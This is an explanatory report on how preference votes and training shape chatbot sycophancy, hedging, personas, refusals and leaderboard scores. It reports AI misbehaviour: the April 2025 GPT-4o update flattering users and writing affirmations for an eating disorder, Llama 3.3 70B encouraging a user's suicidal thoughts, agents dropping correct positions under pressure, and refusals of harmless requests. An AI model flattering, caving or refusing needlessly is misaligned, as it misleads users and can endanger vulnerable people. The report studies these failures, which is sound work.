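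That is a reason to expect preference training to encourage sycophancy, but agreeing with someone is often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore used a language model to judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The study applied this method to the Anthropic data, Arena votes and Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries.

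| | Anthropic crowdworkers | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

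The gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less. Among the crowdworkers and in Community Alignment, the gap was larger for valid factual claims than for invalid claims about moral or personal matters, which suggests that much of the preference for agreement was reasonable. The opposite was true in Arena, where voters strongly tended to prefer the answer that agreed with users' invalid moral or personal claims. This fits the experiments in which people preferred a chatbot that took their side in a dispute.

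As with length and formatting, the more agreeable answer may also have been better in other ways, so these votes alone can't show what training on them would do.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, for sycophancy after each stage of training. One benchmark measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, another measured how often it sided with the user's stated opinions, and a third measured flattering or evasive responses to personal questions. The table shows average sycophancy across the three models.

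| Benchmark | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Siding with stated opinions | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Flattery and evasion | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it in four others. The average change across all nine was about 0.3 points. Flattery and evasion rose mostly during supervised fine-tuning, although the base models' scores are less comparable because they need a different kind of prompt and often give incoherent answers.

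Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly each training dataset activated the models' internal patterns linked to sycophancy. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that developers' choices of training data are more to blame than users' preferences.

This is good evidence that the preference stage was not the main source of sycophancy in these three models. But human preferences could still have influenced them indirectly. Other chatbots wrote many of the example answers used to train Olmo 3, and the sources for its Instruct version included GPT-4, which had also been through preference training. A model that imitates GPT-4's answers may pick up a style that human raters rewarded. Language models also judged some of Olmo 3's preference pairs, so its preference stage is a weak test of how training on human votes would affect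 a model.

Written instructions can have a similar effect without human votes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to make a language-model judge reward sycophancy, including empathy and social harmony. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with judges told either to emphasise or to play down each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the judges emphasised the values. Emphasising randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. Because the researchers picked the 20 values for this tendency, the result shows that a written rule can encourage sycophancy, but not that typical rules do.

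Information about the user made a larger difference. Across 14 finished models, adding a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. A developer could therefore make a chatbot noticeably more sycophantic by adding a memory feature, without further training.

### Confidence and hedging

The evidence on hedging implicates reward models more directly. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatically confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry scale, they imply that a plain statement with the average score would beat a hedged one with the average score more than 99% of the time.

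Zhou and colleagues also examined which answers people had chosen and found a bias against hedging, but no preference for emphatic confidence. Models with preference training used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while base models and models that had only learned to follow instructions did the reverse. This suggests that preference training changed the balance, although the models may have differed in other ways.

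A later paper, *One Bias After Another* (2026), used four sets of questions to test how often five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it admitted uncertainty than when it didn't. Ideally they would always do so, but in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set they did so less than half the time, and in one only 0.7% of the time. On a set of school mathematics questions, all five models usually scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one.

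With a correction to the reward models, hedged correct answers beat unhedged wrong ones in between 51% and 78% of cases on the mathematics questions, up from between 25% and 47%. Developers can therefore fix part of the bias in the reward model without having to change people's tastes.

Under the formula, even the voters' much milder dislike of hedging could substantially reduce how often a model hedges. On Arena, an answer with tentative hedging wins about 47.5% of the time against an otherwise similar answer without it, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.10. If a model starts by hedging in half of its answers and trains on that difference alone, it ends up hedging in 27% of them when β is 0.1 and in 12% when β is 0.05. A real reward model might not penalise warranted hedges, or it might penalise all hedges more heavily than voters do.

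### Persona directions inside models

A model's warm language, confident tone and habit of agreeing may be parts of one underlying persona, the stable character it presents. Researchers have looked for such personas in models' activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automatic method for finding a persona vector, a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. The method prompts the model to show the trait and then its opposite, and subtracts the average activations in the second case from those in the first. Adding a sycophancy vector while the model is writing makes it flatter the user.

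These vectors can also predict how training data will change a model. When Anthropic trained models on real chatbot conversations that strongly activated the sycophancy vector, the models became more sycophantic than models trained on random conversations. In another test, training on wrong answers to mathematics problems made models give more malicious, sycophantic and made-up responses. Models can therefore change character by imitating examples, without any preference votes.

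In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped a much wider range of characters. They asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. They then used principal component analysis to find the main differences between the roles. In all three models, the first component had roles such as analyst and reviewer at one end and bard, ghost and trickster at the other. The models' ordinary assistant persona lay close to the analyst end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average role to this persona.

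The roles had very similar positions along the first component in all three models, with correlations above 0.92, but the traits closest to each model's default persona differed. They included calm and methodical for Gemma, diplomatic and supportive for Llama, and earnest and educational for Qwen. The first component also depends on which roles the researchers chose, so a list with fewer mythical creatures and more kinds of office worker might have produced a different one.

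The axis seems to build on characters that models learn from ordinary text, before any preference training. When Lu and colleagues added it to the activations of two base models, which had not been trained as assistants, the models described themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Later training places the assistant near one end of the axis, but that training can include example conversations, human preferences and written principles, and the study does not separate their effects.

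*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) followed Olmo 3 7B from the start of its training. Usable persona vectors for several traits appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and they still worked on the finished chatbot. Supervised fine-tuning made the model harder to push towards rudeness, but it didn't become harder to push towards sycophancy and malice until the preference stage.

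This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that preference training made Olmo 3 slightly more sycophantic on all three benchmarks. Yang and colleagues measured the model's usual behaviour, whereas Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured how much further an added vector could push it. A model that already agrees with the user most of the time has less room to become more agreeable.

None of these studies isolates human preferences as the cause of a shared persona. A direct test would start with copies of one model trained only on human-written text. Researchers would train some copies on human choices between pairs of answers, others on a language model's choices between the same pairs, and the rest on random choices. Comparing the copies would show what the human choices added, and repeating the test with several base models would show whether those choices made different models more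 alike.

### Changing the register, or keeping it steady

Users keep some control even when a model has a strong default. Lu and colleagues got models to play most of their 275 roles with only a short instruction. Zhang and colleagues restored some variety with a prompt that asks for several answers and their probabilities. In one comparison, ordinary requests for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" produced three stories about a woman named Elara vanishing from a cold bed. With the new prompt, the model also wrote about the last star going out and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

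On creative tasks, this method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as ordinary requests did. For Tülu's poems, it recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. The probabilities may matter less than asking for several answers at once. People rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 with ordinary requests, 2.93 when the prompt asked for a list, and 3.01 when it also asked for probabilities. The probabilities helped more with poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did no better overall than asking for all possible answers.

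Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made after training can't solve the problem alone. The only such change they tested, stopping the Think model from reasoning before it answered, did not help. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increased variety, but most people ask for one answer with an ordinary prompt, so they still get the default output.

The chat format itself may narrow that default. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the hidden markers separating the user's turns from the model's reduce variety in stories and other open-ended writing. This happens even when the settings allow more randomness.

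A steady register can also make a model safer. Lu and colleagues simulated long conversations and found that models stayed close to their assistant persona during programming and writing tasks, but drifted from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Prompts that assigned a harmful persona got harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when no such persona was assigned.

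To limit the drift, the researchers stopped activations from falling below a set level along the Assistant Axis. This cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional understanding. The researchers did not measure whether the intervention made the models' ordinary answers more alike.

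## Released models whose preference scores and behaviour came apart

Most of the training experiments used small open models. Two commercial releases in April 2025 show what can happen when a large developer relies on people's approval. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users, and Meta advertised an Arena score for a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had not released. Such cases prove that these failures are possible but can't show how common they are, partly because the public hears only about the ones somebody noticed.

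### OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI began rolling out the update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and it wrote them.

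On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. This update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

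A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a plain one on the main signal and 0.3 higher on user feedback, and a model starts out flattering users half the time. With β at 0.1, the formula for preference training predicts that training on the main signal alone would cut flattering answers to 12%. Giving the two signals equal weight would instead put the flattering answer 0.05 ahead and raise its share to 62%, because user feedback favours flattery more than the main signal penalises it.

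### Why the tests did not stop the launch

Before launching a new version of a model, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users and compares the results with the old version's. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and how much people use the model. The users who tried the April update seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good too.

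Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and did not explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it in its launch process. It chose to follow the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

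The case is good evidence that people can prefer a model whose behaviour its developer considers unacceptable. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish how much users preferred the update or how often each version flattered them. The thumbs signal also differs from a pairwise vote, since people rate one answer without seeing an alternative.

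The favourable tests and the later complaints can both be accurate. Average approval can rise even if some users get dangerous answers, and people can enjoy a compliment at first but tire of it with repetition. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help with flattery that people tire of, but perhaps not with flattery they continue to enjoy, as participants did in the three-week experiment with a sycophantic chatbot.

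OpenAI said that under its new launch rules, problems with honesty, reliability or personality could block a launch even if comparisons with users looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a tester's judgement. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users opt in to trying new versions early.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. The company reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good on 13 February 2026, users protested again. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that the newer model's colder personality was part of the reason. In its announcement, quoted by TechRadar,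 OpenAI acknowledged that some users preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

These users had months to get to know the model, so their attachment was based on more than a hasty comparison between two anonymous answers. They wanted versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had considered acceptable, though these were also known for pleasing people. They were not asking for the April update, which lasted only a few days. Some of the anger was also about how OpenAI had handled the change. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement complained of broken promises and too little notice.

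It is hard to tell how many people felt this way. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, but that could be hundreds of thousands of people, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. The figure also understates the model's appeal because it is a share of all users. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that the company had brought the model back only for paying subscribers. Many people also stay with whichever model a product offers by default.

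### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download, in the same month as OpenAI's update. In its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Meta said that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on Arena. That score put the experimental version in second place.

People who tried the released model found that it behaved differently from the experimental version. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this version's answers were consistently longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. Arena then tested the released model, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

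Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid this, and that the name on the leaderboard included the word "Experimental". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on test questions and said the uneven quality people were seeing came from services that had not yet set the models up properly.

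The fall from second place to 32nd shows that changes to a chat model can greatly alter its position on Arena, but not that style alone was responsible. Style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, moved the experimental version only from second to fifth. Emoticons and a cheerful tone might explain some of the remaining gap, but the experimental version may also have given better answers. Meta did not release that version, so outsiders could not run the same benchmarks on both versions.

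The released Maverick's 32nd place does not prove that it was a poor model, since many models had almost the same score. The Decoder noted that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The released Maverick scored slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on an index of seven standard tests. It did much worse on questions about long stories, answering 28.1% correctly with 120,000 tokens of text, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters at the time, or roughly 3,000 tokens, so this weakness could hardly have affected the votes.

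### Testing 27 variants in private

Meta had tried other versions besides Maverick's experimental one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private Meta variants on Arena's main platform in comparisons sampled from January to March 2025, plus 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. Google had ten on the main platform, the start-up Reka had one, and academic labs had none. Developers could see each variant's score and choose which model to release, and Arena did not publish the other scores.

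Singh and colleagues argue that submitting several versions of a model and keeping only the best result inflates the winner's score. Suppose a developer submits two identical copies of a model whose true score is 1400, and each copy is equally likely to measure 1390 or 1410. A single copy averages 1400. With two copies, there is a three in four chance that at least one scores 1410, so the better result averages 1405, a gain of five points with no improvement in the model.

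Real errors vary more smoothly. Chance typically moves a score by about 11 points after 1,000 votes and about 6 after 3,000, by the rough calculation used earlier for Arena's margins of error. The table shows how much the highest score among several identical variants would overstate their true score on average.

| Identical variants | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
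| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B, to Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the scores are not meaningfully different. Arena is right, and with margins this wide, two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer who can publish the higher score still gains from the difference.

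The two sides disagree most about the size of the gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two figures from its simulations, about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objected in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve and that the result depended entirely on the width the researchers chose. The paper's text describes simulating votes and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to them, but the estimated gain still depends on how much the variants are assumed to differ.

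In Arena's own simulation, testing 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each produced a gain of about 11 points, close to the 14 in the table. But 3,000 votes is a generous assumption, since Arena had been announcing scores after 2,000 and its current minimum is 1,000.

### Fresh votes and real differences

Arena also points out that the inflation shrinks as new votes arrive. If a lucky variant's score is 13 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 will halve the error on average, and 27,000 will reduce it to about one point. Until then, even a small error matters because the leading models' scores are close.

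But developers don't usually submit identical copies. Suppose a developer tests 27 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The highest measured score will be about 42 points above the average variant's true score. About 38 of those points reflect a real difference in how much voters like the variants. Only about 4 come from luck, and more votes will remove only those.

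Singh and colleagues found a larger gap when they submitted two versions of Aya Vision 32B that had done about equally well in their internal tests. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine models in between. The gap is a little larger than chance would usually produce, so voters may well have preferred the higher-scoring one.

Arena considers it part of a benchmark's job to help developers find the version people like best. In its first response, quoted by The Decoder, it said that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the scores are wrong, but it assumes that people's preferences are a good target. If voters like flattery, testing 27 variants helps a developer find the most flattering one.

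### Who gets to test, and who gets the data

Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an undisclosed policy that favoured a few large companies. Arena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena had room for. In 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, the company that led the study. Arena said this was two to three times as many as it had tested for xAI or OpenAI. It did not dispute that large companies test more models overall, and said this was natural because they develop more.

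Both sides had money at stake. Cohere's models compete on Arena, which its researchers acknowledge, and Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks.

The other complaint is that some developers get much more data than others. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can collect the visitor's prompt each time the model appears in a comparison. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%. A single model from one of these companies took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while Reka's highest share was 3.3%. Arena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

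Arena also objected that the study put the share of open models at 8.8%, and said the correct figure was 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about which models count as open. The published paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models, whose makers release more than the finished model, and 29.7% for models that people can download but whose makers release less. Together they come to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

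Old prompts are useful because visitors repeat some of them. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Private variants also bring in more prompts. The researchers' share rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when they ran three variants instead of one.

### Training on Arena data

To measure the value of Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of Arena conversations in the training data. They then used GPT-4o to judge each copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. They also tested knowledge with MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects.

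| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while knowledge stayed about the same or fell slightly. Singh and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the model got better at Arena-style prompts without improving in general.

Arena objects that no people voted in this experiment, so the 112% is not definite evidence about its leaderboard. Singh and colleagues defend Arena-Hard by citing its 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. But that correlation comes from comparing different companies' models, and it might not hold for copies of one model trained on Arena conversations. GPT-4o may also give more weight than people do to some features of these conversations.

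Another weakness in the case for overfitting is that a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure whether a model has become better at answering ordinary questions, which is what Arena conversations would be expected to teach. The experiment shows that training on one platform's conversations can greatly improve results on similar prompts without adding knowledge. The researchers would have needed to check the answers' accuracy, or follow people who used them, to find out whether the answers became more useful or only more appealing.

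### What Arena has changed

Arena rewrote its rules after the Maverick episode, in which Meta submitted a different model from the one it released. A developer that wants a score before its model is public must now confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version.

Arena also began publishing a list of retired models in June 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 models had nearly stopped appearing in comparisons, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. In September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the platform started removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. It also began marking the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until the model had received enough new votes after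 its release.

The preliminary label warns readers about lucky variants but doesn't stop developers from choosing them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score and to limit each developer to a fixed number of private tests, such as three at a time. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, does neither. Developers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw any variants they don't like. Arena also still shares conversations from these tests with developers.

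### Three faults with different remedies

A published score overstates how much voters like a model when the developer picks a variant that scored well by luck, or ranks one version and releases another. Arena can correct both problems by collecting new votes on the released version, as it did with Maverick.

Fresh votes do not help when a developer has fitted its model to voters' taste, because voters do prefer that model. Such fitting is harmless if the model has also become more useful, or if people enjoy its style, but it misleads anyone who takes the higher score as a sign of greater knowledge or reliability. Tests that do not depend on votes can reveal when the score has risen without those gains, as the flat MMLU results did for the model trained on Arena conversations.

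A preference score can also measure people's taste accurately without measuring harm. OpenAI had no reason to rig its own tests of the GPT-4o update, and nothing in its account suggests that the users who liked it were unusual, so a larger or fairer sample might have shown the same approval. The company needed a separate test of how often the model flattered people or encouraged them to do something dangerous.

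## Safety-relevant behaviour measured directly

Votes did not reveal to OpenAI that its April 2025 update flattered people. Researchers can compare votes with direct measurements of model behaviour to find out which other safety-relevant behaviours votes miss or penalise. Few studies have measured both in the same conversations, so most comparisons have to combine separate studies. The table shows the most likely reason that votes fail to reward each of six behaviours, and how good the evidence is.

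| Behaviour | Main reason votes fail to reward it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Voters dislike refusals | Strong for refusals in general, weaker for clearly harmful requests |
| Admitting uncertainty | Voters dislike it, though only mildly if the answer still tries to help | Fairly strong |
| Honesty under pressure | Short chats rarely call for it, and voters may dislike it | Thin |
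| Avoiding social bias | Voters cannot see it in one conversation | Thin |
| Reporting work truthfully | Voters cannot see what the agent really did | Good evidence of the failure, none from votes on the same sessions |
| Staying within the user's permission | Ordinary chats never call for it | Good evidence of the failure, none from votes on the same sessions |

### Refusing harmful requests

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) studied how Arena's voters respond when a model declines a request. The data covered 49,938 comparisons in which the voter sent a single prompt. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand to train a classifier, which sorted answers into five types with 88% accuracy.

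In an ethical refusal, the model cites safety, law or morality, while in a technical refusal it cites a limitation, such as having no access to live data. In a disclaimer, the model raises either kind of concern but still tries to help.

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
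| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

These figures include comparisons in which both models refused. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time, technical refusals 13% and disclaimers about a quarter. After Pasch controlled for which models wrote the two answers, how long the answers were and how closely they matched the prompt, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.

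Ethical refusals scored 28.5% if each tie counts as half a win, as it does on Arena. A model that refused 2.7% of prompts on ethical grounds and otherwise matched its rivals would lose only about 4 points on Arena's scale. One that refused 10% of prompts would lose about 15 points, which is most of the gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026.

Part of this penalty is useful feedback, because models also refuse harmless requests. OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects unsafe content, did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals. Many of these were low-stakes, such as requests for jokes or for ways to cheat in a video game.

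Refusals won 11% of the time and lost 43% when the tool had flagged the prompt, compared with 7% and 55% when it had not. Pasch interprets this as a sign that voters accept refusals more readily when the request is clearly harmful. But the comparison does not account for the rival model's answer, and both models are more likely to refuse a flagged prompt, so voters may have been choosing between two refusals rather than approving of one. Ties were also more common for flagged prompts, reaching 51% for prompts about illegal activity.

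A more basic problem with using votes to judge these refusals is that the voter is the person who made the request, while anyone the response might harm has no vote. Someone who asks for help harassing a colleague may well prefer the model that provides it.

### What a refusal does to users

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, points out that Pasch's analysis made no causal adjustment, and uses a natural experiment to estimate how a refusal affects what the user does next. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compares the two cases in public conversation logs from 15 models, adjusting for the content and riskiness of the prompt.

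Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough conversations for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 from March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect.

This supports the view that refusals themselves drive some people away, although an unmeasured difference between the prompts could still explain part of the effect. It also shows that engagement is a limited measure of quality, since refusing may have been the right response to someone who asks for dangerous instructions and leaves without them. In one dataset, refusals seemed to increase further messages, but the increase was not statistically clear. Kireyev attributes it to persistent users trying the same request again.

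The wording of a refusal strongly affects how people judge it. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer won about 9 percentage points more often. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Let Them Down Easy!* that people reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to partial compliance. The way the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people thought it was, while the user's intent explained only 0.04%.

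That last result is a reason not to treat votes as judgments of safety. If people barely consider why someone made a request, their ratings can't show whether a refusal prevented harm or only annoyed an innocent user. The result also suggests that developers can recover some of the lost votes by wording refusals better, without agreeing to more harmful requests.

### Model judges and refusals

Replacing human voters with language models could change how much a refusal lowers a model's ranking. In a companion study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judged the same pairs of answers as human voters. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o as judge, 27% with Llama and 8% with people.

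A fourfold difference exaggerates the disagreement, because the model judges declared far fewer ties. The next table counts each tie as half a win.

| Type of answer | People | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 51.5% | 50.5% | 51.5% |
| Technical refusal | 35.5% | 34.0% | 28.5% |
| Ethical refusal | 28.5% | 40.5% | 34.5% |

Both models still rated ethical refusals more favourably than people did, by 12 and 6 percentage points, but they did not do so for technical refusals. A general preference for short or cautious answers is therefore an unlikely explanation. Pasch suggests that the models favour ethical refusals because they were trained to refuse in the same way.

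A developer who switches from human to model judges will therefore penalize refusals less. This may be an improvement if people undervalue refusals, but the model judges could equally be rewarding needless ones. Pasch takes no position on which side is right, and this can't be determined from the votes without separately deciding which requests a model ought to refuse.

### Admitting uncertainty

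Technical refusals also provide evidence about honesty. Declining to give today's gold price is an honest response from a model without live data. Any price from a rival without live data is a guess, but a voter who doesn't look up the price may vote for it. Pasch did not check whether the answers that beat technical refusals were correct, so we can't tell from the 13% win rate how often this happened.

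*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) makes a more direct comparison. Participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinations (plausible but made-up answers), and least satisfied when the chatbot said it could not answer. When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but participants were still slightly less satisfied overall than those whose chatbot never refused.

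Seeing refusals did not significantly change how satisfied people were with the chatbot's other answers, so the study found no sign that a model gains credibility by admitting ignorance. A leaderboard vote usually follows a single exchange, which gives a model even less opportunity to gain credibility this way.

Arena voters dislike hedging much less than they dislike refusals, and some like it. Reward models can be harsher, often scoring a wrong answer higher when it expresses no uncertainty. The evidence suggests that voters penalise admissions of ignorance mainly when they get nothing else from the answer. Voters also can't see the benefit of an honest "I don't know" unless they know what mistake it prevented. Showing them the correct answer before they vote might therefore reduce the penalty, which makes it easier to correct than the penalty for refusing harmful requests.

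### Honesty under pressure

A model may give an honest answer and then abandon it when the user objects, or when its instructions reward a different answer. Testing this takes several turns, but about 86% of the conversations in the Arena data that Pasch used had only one, so most votes could not reflect this behaviour.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) describes a direct test of safety-relevant behaviour. It covers 37 behaviours in conversations that put a model under pressure over several turns, and it grades how the model behaves instead of marking each answer right or wrong. The test uses several turns because there is evidence that attempts to make models misbehave succeed more often that way than in a single prompt. A model's behaviour in a one-question vote may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour later in a conversation.

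Asking models about their own honesty is not a good substitute for measuring it directly. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that answers to questions about a model's values, or about what it would do in an imagined situation, may reveal little about a model that can use tools and act in the real world.

In its work on longer agent sessions, Arena found that agents sometimes push back against users but usually give way under further pressure, a pattern it calls "bluster". Arena didn't publish rates of bluster by model, so we can't tell whether the models people prefer do it more or less often.

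Voters may dislike it when a model holds its position under pressure from a user. Arena's voters tended to prefer answers that agreed with users' invalid moral or personal claims, and people in experiments rated a chatbot higher when it took their side in a dispute. Neither finding shows how people would vote if one model stuck to a correct fact and its rival gave in. Users might respect the first model if they later learned it was right. Without a direct comparison, the claim that voters penalize honesty under pressure is plausible but poorly tested.

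### Social bias across conversations

Bias is hard to see in a single conversation because it usually consists of treating similar people differently. Suppose a model writes a strong essay in favour of one party's tax policy and a weak one in favour of the other's. A user who sees only the strong essay has no reason to complain, and a user who sees only the weak one may think the model is just a poor writer. To detect the bias, someone has to send both requests and compare the essays.

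Direct tests do exactly this. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports political even-handedness scores for several recent models:

| Model | Even-handedness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 10% |

Four of the five models scored between 82% and 91%, so voters would have little difference to detect among them. Grok scored much lower, a real difference in behaviour that individual voters could easily miss.

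A model can be even-handed without irritating users. The study separately measured how often models added caveats or counterarguments when a user had asked for only one side, which voters might well dislike. It treats this as a stylistic choice largely independent of even-handedness. An even-handed model can write a persuasive essay for whichever side the user requests, as long as it does so equally well for both.

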